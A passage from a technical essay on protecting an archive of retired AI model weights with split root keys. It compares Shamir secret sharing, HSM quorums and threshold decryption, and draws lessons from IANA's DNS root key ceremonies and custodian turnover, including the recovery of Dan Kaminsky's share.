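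| 3 of 3 | 27% | 0.013% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.018% | 0.38% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.019% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.0006% |

On these figures, the IACR's move from three of three trustees to two of three made lockout about ten times less likely but collusion nearly 60 times more likely. Adding people gives a better tradeoff. A five-of-seven split is about as likely to lock the developer out as two of three, but collusion is about 1,200 times less likely.

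Shamir suggested n = 2k − 1, so that a bare majority of the shares is enough to recover the key. With seven custodians, that is four shares. The developer can lose any three and still use the key, and a thief who steals three of the remaining four learns nothing about it.

Theft is the more serious of the events in the two columns because it is permanent. If three custodians are on holiday, the developer can usually try again the following week, and an archive that restores a model once every few years can tolerate a 2.6% chance of this delay. Considering only a single moment, an archive should therefore choose a fairly large quorum, such as five of seven. Over 30 years the answer changes, because the losses of custodians who die or disappear for good add up.

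### When custodians fail together

The formulas multiply probabilities, which assumes that one custodian's problems are independent of another's. In Security Magazine, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave reasons for not relying on one person: people can be corrupted, fall ill or go on vacation. These things often happen to several people at the same time.

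Holidays alone make a quorum noticeably harder to reach. Suppose each custodian is unreachable 30% of the time during the fifth of the year when most people travel, and 5% of the time otherwise. The average is still 10%, but the chance that a quorum of five of seven is unavailable, averaged over the year, rises from 2.6% to 7.4%.

A single event that affects every custodian does more damage. If all seven work in one office, and there is a 1% chance that a fire, flood or police cordon keeps them all from their shares, the lockout risk for a key that needs any three of seven shares rises from 0.018% to just over 1%. Adding 20 custodians in the same building would leave it at 1%. If three of the seven die on the same flight and nobody can find their shares, a key that needs five shares is permanently lost, while one that needs four can still be recovered using all four remaining shares.

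The risk of collusion depends even more on whether the keyholders are independent. Seven employees of one developer answer to the same chief executive. If there is a 1% chance that all seven would obey an improper order, the collusion risk for five of seven rises from 0.0006% to 1%. A larger quorum would do little to reduce that risk, because all seven would obey the order.

Two limits on how many custodians are in one place reduce the risk of losing the key or having it misused. If any k of n custodians can use the key, no place should hold more than n − k of them, so that a disaster there leaves a quorum elsewhere. No place should hold more than k − 1 either, so that someone who controls it cannot use the key. With a quorum of four of seven, each office can have up to three custodians, and three offices are enough. A quorum of three or five of seven allows only two per office, so the developer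 needs four offices.

The same limits apply to employers, where they are much harder to meet. Antoine Urban of Dfns, a company that builds key-management systems, raised the same condition in a talk at NIST's online workshop *TCPT2* (2026), arguing that it is practical to assume most participants are honest when a fixed set of servers spans independent trust domains. Seven colleagues at one company are closer to a single trust domain. A developer that wants real independence would have to recruit some custodians from outside the company, as the DNS root does, and accept that it can't simply instruct them.

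### Where the key is exposed while people use it

NIST (2019) describes secret sharing as a way to protect secrets at rest. But people have to use the root key to restore a model, and what happens then depends on the design.

The oldest approach is to **rebuild the key in one place**. Shamir imagined a machine for signing company cheques. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share, and the machine accepts any three cards, assembles a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir argued that nobody has to protect the machine against inspection, because it stores no secret between uses. It still needs protection against tampering, since someone could alter it to keep the key the next time it ran.

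An archive that worked like this would expose its root key in a computer's memory every time it restored a model. The custodians might have met to recover only one model, but anyone who copied the key could then read the other 39 without a quorum. The scheme prevents fewer than k people from reconstructing the key, but it doesn't limit how the key is used once k people have reconstructed it.

Another design, the one assumed so far for the 40 models, **keeps the whole key in an HSM and uses the quorum to unlock it**. The root key is never in an ordinary computer's memory. If the seven custodians' smart cards hold only credentials and not shares of the key, a thief who steals all of them can't recover the key without the HSM. For the same reason, the developer loses the archive if the HSM breaks, even with all seven cards.

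Developers therefore need a backup, and they usually use secret sharing to make it. Obser and Pels describe HSMs that split a private key into pieces internally and hand the pieces to custodians, enough of whom can together restore the key. During normal use the key stays in the device, and custodians combine their pieces only to load it into a replacement. The device is the weak point because its software enforces the quorum as a rule. A flaw in that software, or an administrator with the power to change the rule, could bypass the custodians.

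**Threshold decryption** avoids assembling the key at all. Helios worked this way with all three trustees, and Shamir's scheme extends it to any k of n. Let the custodians hold shares of a private key s = 13, and let the public key be $h = g^s$. In simplified form, the archive stores each data key K as

$$(a, b) = (g^r,\; K \cdot h^r),$$

where r is a random number that the software discards. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 each raise a to the power of their own share and send in only the result. A computer then combines the results with the same multipliers as before, used this time as exponents:

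$$(a^{25})^{3} \cdot (a^{10})^{-3} \cdot a^{30} = a^{75} = a^{13} = h^r.$$

Dividing b by this gives the data key. The computer now has $a^{13}$, but at realistic sizes it can't calculate 13 from that. As NIST explains, the key stays split even during the computation, so a thief has to break into k separate devices. The custodians' devices can also generate the key jointly, so that it never exists in one piece. If a dealer generates it and hands out the shares, it exists whole once, at the start.

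Threshold decryption does not protect the data key once it is in use, so an intruder who controls the computer that decrypts the weight files gets one model. If the custodians rebuild the root key there instead, the intruder gets all 40. Threshold decryption also requires the custodians to have working devices and compatible software every time, which would be hard to guarantee in 2050. If the shares come from Shamir's scheme, k custodians can still rebuild the key by hand when the software no longer runs.

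### The state of threshold standards in 2026

NIST sets the cryptographic standards that much of the industry follows, but it has not standardised any threshold scheme. Its list of publications on the subject contains reports, a roadmap and a call for submissions. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), published in final form in January, calls for specifications, open-source code, performance tests and notes on patents from research teams. NIST will publish the submissions it accepts so that others can examine them. A NIST report comparing the schemes was due around 2027 and may lead to recommendations later.

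The process is running late. Brandão and Peralta planned for complete packages by 19 October 2026, but the last preview talks took place only on 13 October, and NIST said it would confirm the deadlines after them. About 40 of the 60 previews on NIST's list cover digital signatures, which cryptocurrency companies and certificate authorities need but archives don't. Seven cover public-key encryption, and three cover symmetric ciphers or related functions.

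Even fewer schemes suit data that must stay secret until the 2050s. The scheme in the worked example is unsuitable because a quantum computer could recover its private key from the public one. Brandão and Peralta warn that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable public-key encryption by 2035, when an archive started in 2026 would be nine years old. Only two entries, Holocron and THQC, propose threshold decryption for public-key methods that NIST has selected. Others use new methods designed for threshold use. Amber, for instance, is a post-quantum scheme for delivering a symmetric key, which is what an archive needs. *Amber Preview* (Lapiha, 2026) says the scheme avoids the heavy machinery of fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it.

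A developer could also keep its symmetric root key and have the custodians' devices run the cipher jointly. MPC MINIons and Symphony propose this for AES. Threshcon proposes it for Ascon, a newer and lighter NIST cipher, but its design is secure only while fewer than a third of the participants are corrupt. With seven custodians, at most two can be corrupt, whereas a key split by Shamir's method so that any five of seven can rebuild it stays secret from any four.

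These designs are also new. TALUS, a threshold signature scheme presented at the July workshop, had a flaw that let attackers recover the key, and its designers revised their slides in September to describe a repair. A similar flaw in an archive's scheme would let attackers decrypt every copy they had already stolen. A developer setting up an archive in 2026 is therefore safer with an HSM that several custodians unlock and a backup key split by Shamir's method. The developer can move to threshold decryption later by rewrapping 40 data keys.

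## How key ceremonies generate, use and witness a root key

Even when several custodians must unlock an HSM together and its backup is split among them, its security depends on how it was set up. If one administrator generated the root key alone, the custodians can't know whether someone took an extra copy off site. A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded session in which people generate, use, move or destroy a root key. The record gives later custodians evidence of what happened before they took over. The Domain Name System's key ceremonies have the fullest public record.

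The key-signing key of the DNS root zone is the private key at the top of the DNSSEC system of signatures. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, controls it through staff at the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). They use it only to sign the working keys that the American company Verisign uses to sign the rest of the root zone, so they take it out of its safe about four times a year.

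### An afternoon in Culpeper

IANA held its 63rd ceremony on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia, to sign Verisign's working key for the first quarter of 2027. It was scheduled to run from 1 p.m. to 5:30 p.m., according to *Root KSK Ceremony 63*. The August ceremony was at the second site, in El Segundo, California, according to *Root KSK Ceremony 62*. Each site holds everything needed to use the key, so either can operate without the other. IANA keeps the day after each ceremony free in case something goes wrong, as when a safe jammed in 2020.

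IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes the rooms as a series of tiers. Visitors pass through three outer tiers to reach the ceremony room, which has the only door into a cage with two safes. The equipment safe holds the HSMs, and the credentials safe holds safe deposit boxes. Nobody may be alone in the ceremony room or the cage.

The ceremony administrator carries out most of the script, while an internal witness checks each step and records every deviation. Two safe controllers each know the combination of one safe, and neither may ever learn the other's job. Each site has seven Crypto Officers, volunteers from the internet's technical community who have no ties to ICANN or Verisign. Each officer keeps a metal key to one deposit box. The script requires three of them, but IANA tries to have at least four in the room, according to its *Key Ceremony Roles*.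 An outside auditor also attends.

The administrator and the witness first take the officers and one controller into the cage. In an early script from ICANN's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Scripts*, the controller opens the credentials safe while hiding the combination from the camera, then logs the time and reason, and the witness initials the entry. Each deposit box has two locks, one for the officer's key and one for the administrator's guard key, which fits every box at that site. The box holds a smart card in a numbered tamper-evident bag. The officer reads the number aloud so that everyone can compare it with the number in the script. A second controller opens the equipment safe, which holds the HSM.

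Staff start a laptop from an operating system that IANA has published along with its checksum. Neither the laptop nor the HSM has any outside network connection. Three officers then insert their cards into the HSM, one at a time, and enter a PIN. IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) lists 11223344 as the PIN for every card. Because the PIN is public, it doesn't restrict access, but officers can't be locked out by forgetting it. Access is restricted by keeping the cards behind two locks inside a safe.

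The ceremony must also guard against a false request. Verisign sends a file of the public keys it wants signed beforehand, and anyone who could swap that file would get a genuine signature on a false key. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, a Verisign employee proves their identity and reads out 32 words, one for each byte of the file's checksum (one list began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk"), while the others compare them with the words on the laptop's screen. The administrator tells the program to sign only if the words match. The program then produces signatures for nine ten-day slots, each valid for 21 days, so one ceremony covers a quarter.

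At the November ceremony, staff ran the signing program four times. ICANN was replacing the root key and, according to DNS-OARC, a forum for DNS operators, planned to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027. It therefore wanted signatures ready whether it went ahead with the change, paused it or reversed it. The ceremony was due to start at 18:00 UTC, and the names of the published log files show that the four runs began between 19:25 and 19:40. Signing therefore took perhaps a quarter of an hour of the four-and-a-half-hour ceremony.

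Before anyone leaves, staff seal the equipment and the cards in numbered bags and return them to the safes. IANA then publishes the script with the witness's notes, the footage from three cameras, and the laptop and HSM logs. An independent accounting firm audits the whole operation every year, and IANA keeps the audit records for at least ten years after the first.

### Making the key and its copies

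IANA generates root keys far less often than it uses them. It generated the first at Culpeper on 16 June 2010, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 1*. *Root Zone KSK ceremony* (Filip, 2023), written by a Crypto Officer, describes an April 2023 session that included generating a new key. The session involved 19 people, took three and a half hours and had a 44-page script.

Under the 2022 procedure, officers first unlock one HSM, which generates the key. The administrator then announces the key's fingerprint, a checksum that identifies it, to the witnesses. Next, the HSM writes encrypted copies of the key onto portable media, two for each site. Staff load the key from one of these copies into every other HSM in the building, which immediately shows that the backup works. Couriers carry the remaining copies to the second site and should not travel together.

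IANA puts the key into service only after the copies have arrived. If it loses track of a copy in transit, even briefly, it has to treat the key as compromised and never use it. Abandoning the key a year later would be a crisis, but at this stage it does little harm because nothing depends on the key yet.

The HSM encrypts the copies under a storage master key, which IANA splits into seven shares, and any five shares can rebuild it. The seven Recovery Key Share Holders are also outsiders. Each keeps a share on a smart card in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar, and proves once a year that it is still there. IANA's staff therefore hold the encrypted copies but can't read them without five share holders, who don't have the copies themselves. IANA has begun to use HSMs from a second manufacturer, which protect backups with a domain key, and ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root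 Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets the same quorum of five out of seven for that key.

### Checking the one-in-a-million claim

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2020), a public statement of how the operator handles its keys, sets out who must be present. Getting into the cage takes one administrator and one internal witness. Opening each of the two safes takes one of its two controllers, and activating the HSM takes three of the seven Crypto Officers. IANA counts this as seven people from four roles. Using a backup takes five of the seven share holders to rebuild the storage master key, and an administrator, a witness and a controller to fetch the encrypted copy.

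IANA adds that the chance of finding a dishonest group large enough for any of these tasks is below one in a million, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. It shows no calculation, but its own staffing rules are enough to attempt one. Suppose that people are dishonest independently of one another, as in the formulas for custodians above. With a administrators and w witnesses to choose from, the chance that a dishonest group could use the HSM at one site is

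$$P = (1-0.95^{a})\,(1-0.95^{w})\,(1-0.95^{2})^2 \times 0.00376.$$

The first factor is the chance that at least one administrator is dishonest, and the second is the chance that at least one witness is. The squared factor covers the two safes, and 0.00376 is the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest. The 2022 procedure calls for at least two administrators and two witnesses in total, and preferably four of each.

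| What the dishonest group could do | Odds per million, two of each | Odds per million, four of each |
|---|---|---|
| Use the HSM at one particular site | 0.34 | 1.2 |
| Use the HSM at one site or the other | 0.68 | 2.5 |
| Rebuild the key from a copy at one particular site | 0.006 | 0.02 |

So the claim holds with the minimum staff but fails narrowly with the number IANA prefers, because a larger pool has more people who could be corrupted. It also depends on reading the backup rules together. The odds that five of the seven share holders are dishonest are about six in a million, though those five alone would have nothing to decrypt.

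The assumptions matter more than these small differences. If 10% of people were dishonest, the first figure in the table would rise from 0.34 to about 33 per million. The people are also not independent, because administrators, witnesses and safe controllers are all staff. If their employer pressed all of them to cooperate, only the officers would be left to prevent misuse, and the chance that three of the seven officers would also cooperate is 0.38%.

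The officers can't physically stop a determined group of staff either. IANA has a procedure for forcing open a deposit box when an officer loses the key. The 2020 practice statement requires three officers to be present whenever anyone opens a box, but the 2022 procedure lists a minimum of one for this kind of session. Four dishonest staff (an administrator, a witness and two controllers) could ignore both rules, force open three boxes, take out the cards and type in the PIN, which everybody knows. The odds of finding those four are about 90 in a million.

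A theft would leave broken locks, missing footage and gaps in the logs, which the officers would notice at the next ceremony. That is nearly enough for the DNS root, because IANA's policy singles out undetected theft or misuse of the key as completely unacceptable, and IANA can publish an interim replacement key within 48 hours of detecting a theft. The officers mainly help detect theft, and they have less control over the HSM than the quorum suggests.

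### Certificate authorities

Certificate authorities hold the other well-known root keys. Browser makers decide which authorities their software trusts and set conditions for that trust. They agree common rules with the authorities in the CA/Browser Forum, and outside auditors check the authorities, for example under the WebTrust scheme. ICANN's practice statement for the DNS root carries a notice that it is based on the statement Verisign wrote between 1996 and 2004 for issuing certificates.

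A certificate authority's root key normally signs the keys of a layer below it, and those keys sign website certificates. *What Is a Root CA Key Ceremony?*, a guide by Encryption Consulting, which sells such services, advises an authority to decide before the ceremony whether to have two layers or three. It also recommends checking the draft script against the practice statement's sections on key generation, HSMs, the quorum, the room and the staff before finalising either document.

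The advice on layers applies directly to a weight archive, where adding a layer later means rewrapping every data key. A certificate authority's root key also resembles an archive key in being idle most of the time, since it is needed only when the authority adds or replaces a key in the layer below. But browser makers can stop trusting an authority, which gives it a commercial reason to follow the script even when that becomes tedious, and nobody has comparable power over a developer that stores old models.

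### What changes when the key guards a secret

A weight archive can reuse much of the DNS procedure unchanged: the script, the numbered bags, the storage of encrypted copies apart from shares, and the rule that nothing may depend on a key until its backups are in place and someone has loaded them. But four other parts depend on conditions that an archive doesn't meet.

A thief who opened an archive's HSM could leave with 40 data keys, and discovering a broken lock three months later would be too late to recover them. A developer should therefore let the custodians keep their own cards, well away from the HSM, so that people at the site can't get the cards by breaking a lock. The cards can then go missing, and a card carried around needs a secret PIN, which its owner may forget after three years without using it. The developer can accept these risks if the backup shares don't depend on the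 cards or the PINs.

The DNS key is also used on a schedule. From June 2010 to November 2026 IANA held 63 ceremonies, close to one a quarter, and each showed that the safes opened, the cards worked and the key was intact. If the key had vanished, staff would have found out at the next ceremony at the latest, when they still had signatures for at least another 33 days. If they expect trouble, they can also make signatures further ahead and store them. An archive can't safely keep a similar reserve, because unwrapping data keys in advance, in case the custodians can't meet later, would create the unprotected copies that the root key exists to prevent.

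How long routine work keeps an archive's root key in use depends on the developer. Anthropic's list of retired models has grown by about three identifiers a quarter. A developer that wrapped the data keys of its newly retired models every three months would use its root key as often as IANA does. This routine ends when the company stops releasing models or fails, which is also when custodians are most likely to drift away.

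Secrecy limits what witnesses can see. A DNS ceremony produces signatures that will be public anyway, so IANA can film it and publish the files. An archive ceremony may instead produce a data key, which nobody in the room should see. IANA also publishes the addresses of both sites and the names of the people who hold cards and shares, but an archive's developer should keep such details private.

The last difference is how long the key must be kept. IANA expects to use a root key for about five years, then destroys it and forbids archiving it, because an old signing key is a risk with no remaining use. In an archive, old tapes may still depend on a superseded root key, so copying the DNS procedure's instruction to destroy such keys at the next session could make models unrecoverable.

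IANA's 2022 procedure also requires at least 35 people for one key at two sites, or 41 if IANA fills every role as it prefers. The officers and share holders among them are not contractually bound to do the job. That independence makes them useful as witnesses, but a developer with a 30-year archive would be relying on people who may stop coming.

### A ceremony for the 40 models

The developer in the example has seven custodians. Suppose it adds an administrator, a witness and four safe controllers (two for each of two safes), bringing the total to 13 people, and buys two HSMs. Each custodian holds a card for unlocking an HSM and, in a different place, a share of the storage key that protects the backup.

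It can set the two quorums separately. Requiring five of seven cards suits unlocking, where a delay hardly matters, and requiring four of seven suits the shares, which are the last resort if both HSMs fail. If 5% of people are dishonest, as assumed earlier, the odds that four share holders are dishonest are about 190 in a million. If the encrypted copy of the root key is in a safe inside a second safe, each with its own controllers, those four also need a dishonest controller for each safe, and the odds fall to about two in a million. That is close to the figures for the DNS root, and it relies on the same doubtful assumption that colleagues are independent.

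The founding ceremony would run as follows:

1. The developer rehearses the whole script with a throwaway key. On the day, staff compare the HSMs' serial numbers with a list that the manufacturer sent separately, as IANA does, and the witness records the checksum of all the software.
2. The first HSM generates the root key. A symmetric key has no public half whose fingerprint the administrator could announce, so the HSM encrypts a fixed message with the key, and the witness writes down the first few bytes of the result. This check value doesn't help anyone find the key, but any later session with the same key must reproduce it.
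3. The HSM encrypts a copy of the root key under the storage key and splits the storage key into seven shares. Each custodian seals one in a numbered bag after the next step.
4. Custodians 1, 2, 3 and 4 combine their shares in the second HSM, load the encrypted copy and compare check values. Staff wipe the second HSM and repeat this with custodians 1, 2, 3 and 5, then with 1, 2, 3 and 6, and finally with 1, 2, 3 and 7.
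5. The first HSM wraps the data key of a small test file, and the second HSM unwraps it. If the file opens, the first HSM wraps the 40 real data keys. These arrive encrypted under a temporary public key that the HSM made for the session, so that they never lie readable on a memory stick.
6. Staff store the 40 wrapped keys with every copy of the weights, seal the equipment, and take the second HSM and a copy of the encrypted root key to another site.

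The four rounds in step 4 are enough to check all 35 possible groups of four. With a quorum of four, the secret and the shares should all lie on one cubic curve, which any four points determine. If custodians 1, 2, 3 and 5 recover the same secret as custodians 1 to 4, the two groups' curves share the points at 0 (the secret), 1, 2 and 3. They are therefore the same curve, and custodian 5's share lies on it. The same argument covers custodians 6 and 7. Testing only custodians 1 to 4 and then 4 to 7 would use every share in fewer rounds, but those groups have only two points in common (the secret and share 4), so a faulty or dishonest dealer could have put them on different curves. A group with members from both would then recover the wrong secret, perhaps 20 years later.

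Reading a model back requires a different script. The computer that will decrypt the weights first creates a public and private key pair. The request names a single model and includes the public key. In the most important step, which resembles Verisign's list of words, someone from the team that will run the model reads the request's checksum aloud, and the custodians compare it with the screen before five of them insert their cards. The HSM then unwraps one data key and releases it encrypted under the public key in the request. Staff have to configure the HSM on the first day so that it can't release a data key any other way. The custodians can then confirm that one model's key left the room and which computer it was encrypted for, without anyone having to trust the memory stick that carried it.

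In the *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018) from Packet Clearing House, another operator of DNS keys, the administrator checks that the audio recorder is drawing power from a charged backup battery before anyone opens the safe. A training script from NSRC, which teaches network operators, describes a way to store the records that would suit an archive that can't publish them. The organisers seal the script, the recording and the signed statements in two bundles. One stays at the facility, and the witness puts the other in a bank deposit box. An archive should be able to retrieve the second bundle after the witness leaves their job, so the box should be in the name of an office or an outside firm.

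The developer could still publish the date, the number of custodians present, the number of models the key protects and the check value. If the same check value appears every year, outsiders have some evidence that the same root key still works. This evidence is weak if it comes from the developer alone, because the developer could copy last year's value without using the key. An outside witness in the room, as at Culpeper, would make it considerably stronger.

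## Replacing custodians who leave, die or change roles

The seven custodians at the founding ceremony won't all be available when somebody needs an old model in year 25. The developer has to replace them over the years while keeping a quorum and preventing former custodians from using the key. How it does this depends on how fast custodians leave. IANA has published enough information to estimate that rate for the DNS root key.

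### Sixteen years of IANA's custodians

IANA appointed 21 people in 2010: seven Crypto Officers at each of its two sites and seven Recovery Key Share Holders. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, four of them were still serving in November 2026: one officer in El Segundo, none in Culpeper, and three share holders. Two people who joined later have also left, which makes 19 departures in about 343 years of combined service, a departure rate of 5.5% a year.

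If IANA had not replaced departing custodians, it would have lost the use of its key. According to the dates in IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the Culpeper site would have dropped below its quorum of three officers in April 2023, and the El Segundo site in February 2025. The backup needs five share holders, and only three of the original seven have remained since April 2024, when IANA replaced two at one ceremony.

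Six custodians left before the end of 2021 and 13 left from 2022 to 2025, so the yearly departure rate rose from about 2.5% to about 15%. IANA replaced nobody between October 2017 and May 2022. Davies (2022), who heads IANA, noted in slides that many representatives had served since 2010 and were looking to move on. All seven posts in Culpeper then changed hands within four years. Robert Seastrom, the last of the original officers there, had served for 15 years.

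IANA may now retire an officer after five years, though one officer stayed three times that long. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, the longest-serving officers go first, and IANA retires at most one at each regular ceremony so that the others can pass on what they know. At four ceremonies a year, replacing all 14 officers would take three and a half years. When an officer resigns, the resignation takes the place of a scheduled retirement. The limit doesn't cover resignations, and IANA replaced two officers at once in November 2022 and again in February 2025.

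An officer who resigns must keep serving until IANA has found a successor and inducted them at a ceremony. IANA also keeps a pool of backups (12 people in November 2026) who meet the same requirements as serving custodians and can step in immediately. An officer who misses every ceremony in a year can lose the post. Share holders have no term limit and rarely travel, which may be why they have left at about 3.5% a year, compared with 6.5% for officers.

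A developer could copy most of these rules. The duty to stay until a successor arrives is the weakest, because IANA's volunteers have no binding contract and an employee who has resigned may be working for a competitor within a month. A developer needs trained backups more than IANA does.

### How long a quorum lasts

In ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), Steve Crocker, a former chair of ICANN's board, asked whether seven custodians was the right number. He suggested modelling the chance of collusion against the chance that too many custodians are absent. He said IANA had no data on collusion but more than a decade of data on absence. He had once tried a simple version of this model and found that reaching the protection people might expect would take far more custodians.

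The departure rate allows a rough version of his exercise. Suppose that each custodian leaves at a constant yearly rate h, independently of the others. The probability that one of them is still there after T years is

$$s = e^{-hT}.$$

At 5.5% a year, s is 33% after 20 years. If nobody replaces the people who leave, the chance that at least k of the original seven remain is

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{7} \binom{7}{j} s^j (1-s)^{7-j}.$$

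This gives 43% for a quorum of three and only 4.5% for a quorum of five.

If the developer fills every vacancy once a year, it loses the quorum only when it loses more than 7 − k custodians within the same year. The probability of losing any given custodian in a year is $1 - e^{-h}$, or 5.4%. With a quorum of five, the chance of losing three or more of the seven custodians is therefore 0.46% a year, or about 9% over 20 years.

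The table repeats both calculations at 15% a year, roughly IANA's rate from 2022 to 2025. This rate stands in for employee turnover at a technology company, which varies widely between firms and years.

| Quorum | Still available after 20 years without replacements, at 5.5% | The same, at 15% | Lost at some point in 20 years with yearly replacements, at 5.5% | The same, at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
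| 3 of 7 | 43% | 0.4% | 0.02% | 1.7% |
| 4 of 7 | 17% | 0.02% | 0.5% | 17% |
| 5 of 7 | 4.5% | 0.0006% | 9% | 72% |

A quorum of five looks worst over 20 years, although it looked best at a single moment. In the example archive, unlocking an HSM takes five of the seven cards, and opening the backup takes four of the seven shares. If three custodians become unavailable, the HSMs stay locked, but the other four can rebuild the root key from the backup. If a fourth becomes unavailable before the developer acts, the 40 models can no longer be decrypted. The middle row therefore gives the risk of permanent loss. At 15% turnover, filling vacancies every three months instead of every year cuts that risk from 17% to 0.5%.

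These figures are pessimistic in one way, because they assume that the card and the share are lost with every departure. Most people who resign hand them over. If only one departure in ten led to their loss, the 17% would fall to about 0.003%.

They are also optimistic because people don't leave at a constant rate. After 16.4 years at 5.5% a year, the model predicts that eight or nine of IANA's 21 original custodians would still be serving, but four were. Departures also come in groups, when a generation retires or a company lays off a department. A developer that replaces people promptly is at greater risk from four departures in one month than from the steady loss that the model describes.

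### Dan Kaminsky's share

IANA had to recover a dead custodian's share in 2021. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher and one of the seven share holders, had taken his share away from the first ceremony in 2010 and confirmed every year that it was safe. When he died in April 2021, IANA had no written procedure for losing a share holder. It added one that September.

Kim Davies described the search at the workshop where Crocker spoke. IANA had no emergency contact for Kaminsky. It waited a few weeks, then found members of his extended family because they were giving interviews about him. They referred IANA to an attorney, who had to sort the genuine enquiries from the false ones. His parents knew about his role and wanted to help, but they didn't know where the share was because he had kept its location secret, as he was supposed to.

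The family found nothing among his belongings in San Francisco. They worked out that he had probably used a safe deposit box in New York, but not which bank. Settling his estate took many months, and getting access was slow even after they had identified the likely branch. His family flew to New York just to have the box drilled open, and found the share inside. Davies collected it the next day and took it to Los Angeles, still in the tamper-evident bag from 2010. IANA filled the post in May 2022, after about 13 months, by appointing David Lawrence at the ceremony described in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 45* (2022).

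The backup stayed usable throughout because six share holders remained. IANA could have issued new shares to everybody, but that requires all seven holders in one place, which the pandemic prevented, so it concentrated on finding the old share. Davies thought that in normal times IANA might have given up the search after a month or two and called the holders together.

He concluded that IANA could either ask custodians for emergency contacts and some clue to where they keep their shares, or assume that a dead custodian's share is unrecoverable and plan accordingly. By October 2022, IANA had made share holders responsible for recording where their shares were, and it asked each to name an emergency contact. Crocker proposed encrypting such records so that several people would have to cooperate to read one.

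A developer should do both. Records of where the shares are would have shortened the search for the bank, but not the months it took the family to get into the box. An archive can't let its margin depend on probate, so the developer should set a date, perhaps 60 days after a death, when it treats the share as lost and issues new shares to every custodian. If the old share turns up later, the developer should destroy it.

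### When custodians are alive but can't come

The pandemic kept the custodians away all at once. Their limited availability had already concerned IANA in February 2020, when a jammed safe delayed a ceremony by four days. One worry noted in slides by IANA (2020) was whether staff could finish before the custodians had to fly home.

In March it sent an ICANN mailing list three options for the ceremony due on 23 April. It would hold the ceremony as planned if it could. Otherwise it would try a different date with officers based in the United States, and as a last resort it would use only staff.

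It used a version of the last plan. According to Kühne, four officers sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who stood in for them. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* described the plan beforehand. The officers wrapped the keys in opaque material and posted them in tamper-evident bags. Staff would open the bags only during the ceremony, so that each officer could check on the livestream that their key was as they had sent it. Afterwards, four different employees would each return one key by courier. IANA had considered drilling the boxes, but a locksmith had just spent 20 hours on the jammed safe.

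Some people in the DNS community objected to using the credentials without their holders. In an exchange recorded by Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, Sergey Myasoedov warned that this would "shatter confidence" in the model. Davies asked what worried him and how IANA could remedy it, since it might have no choice but to use them. Another participant asked how anyone could prove that nothing bad happened after the cameras went off, while staff still had the keys. Kisteleki (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, answered that nobody could. He did not doubt that the community trusted the staff, but he saw that the arrangement depended on that trust.

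To delay its next ceremony, IANA made nine months' worth of signatures at the April ceremony instead of the usual three. The next one took place in February 2021 with seven local staff on site and covered another nine months, as Pavez (2020) announced. But IANA put off replacing custodians, and a change of root key planned for 2021 was delayed because custodians could not travel, according to a timeline from NOG.FI. After further delays, the new key was due to enter use in October 2026.

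IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) sets out what staff do when officers are absent. They reschedule the ceremony if the current signatures will last long enough. Otherwise, the officers send in their keys under seal if time permits. If the keys can't arrive, staff drill the boxes open and film themselves doing it. Once a quorum can travel again, IANA holds an extra ceremony and gives out new box keys. If a long absence looks likely, staff can make extra signatures in advance with senior management's approval.

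If every HSM has failed and the share holders are unavailable, staff following the procedure generate and publish a temporary key, but an archive does not have this option.

An archive can usually wait while its custodians are unable to travel, because nothing expires. Waiting becomes dangerous when custodians can't be replaced either, as happened at IANA. If two of the seven custodians die or disappear during a two-year interruption, losing two more would leave too few to decrypt the archive. A developer should be able to enrol a new custodian without gathering all the others, for instance by holding the session at either site with whichever five can reach it.

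Letting staff stand in for absent custodians is riskier in an archive than it was at IANA. Somebody who misuses the cards of five absent custodians after a session can unwrap all 40 data keys without producing a published signature that would reveal the misuse. The developer should issue new cards as soon as the emergency is over.

### Ways of handing over

The simplest way to replace a custodian is to pass on what they hold. A departing IANA share holder hands over the sealed bag anywhere convenient for both holders, the ceremony administrator and a witness check its number, and the successor confirms that nobody has tampered with it. The share doesn't change, so the method depends on the seal. A custodian who has memorized a share or copied it from paper still has it after handing over the original.

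When one officer replaces another, the departing officer opens the deposit box and both check the contents. Staff then change the lock, so the old key no longer works, and give the successor two new keys. If custodians keep their own cards, as in the example archive, the equivalent is to register a new card with the HSMs and cancel the old one.

Cancelling a departing custodian's card matters because some devices can copy cards. ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) reports that staff can clone an existing set of credentials at any later time on the HSMs ICANN chose that year. A clone is useful as a spare, but if a developer gives one to the successor and doesn't collect the original, either person can act as that custodian.

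If the outgoing custodian tells a successor the PIN and the successor doesn't change it, both people know it. The successor should choose a new one at the session, before the outgoing custodian leaves the room.

The most thorough method is to give every custodian new shares. A working HSM that holds the secret can split it again and export a fresh set. IANA reissued its share holders' cards in April 2024, almost 14 years after it handed out the originals. Its procedure for issuing new shares also generates a new storage master key, which staff then load into every HSM.

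If no device holds the secret, the custodians can still renew their shares without assembling it. Amir Herzberg and colleagues described how in 1995. The earlier example split the secret 13 into shares of 25, 10, 30, 23 and 20, using arithmetic modulo 31, so that any three could recover it. Each custodian now picks a random polynomial whose value at x = 0 is zero and sends every other custodian its value at that person's point. Suppose the polynomials add up to

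$$g(x) = 4x + 7x^2 \pmod{31}.$$

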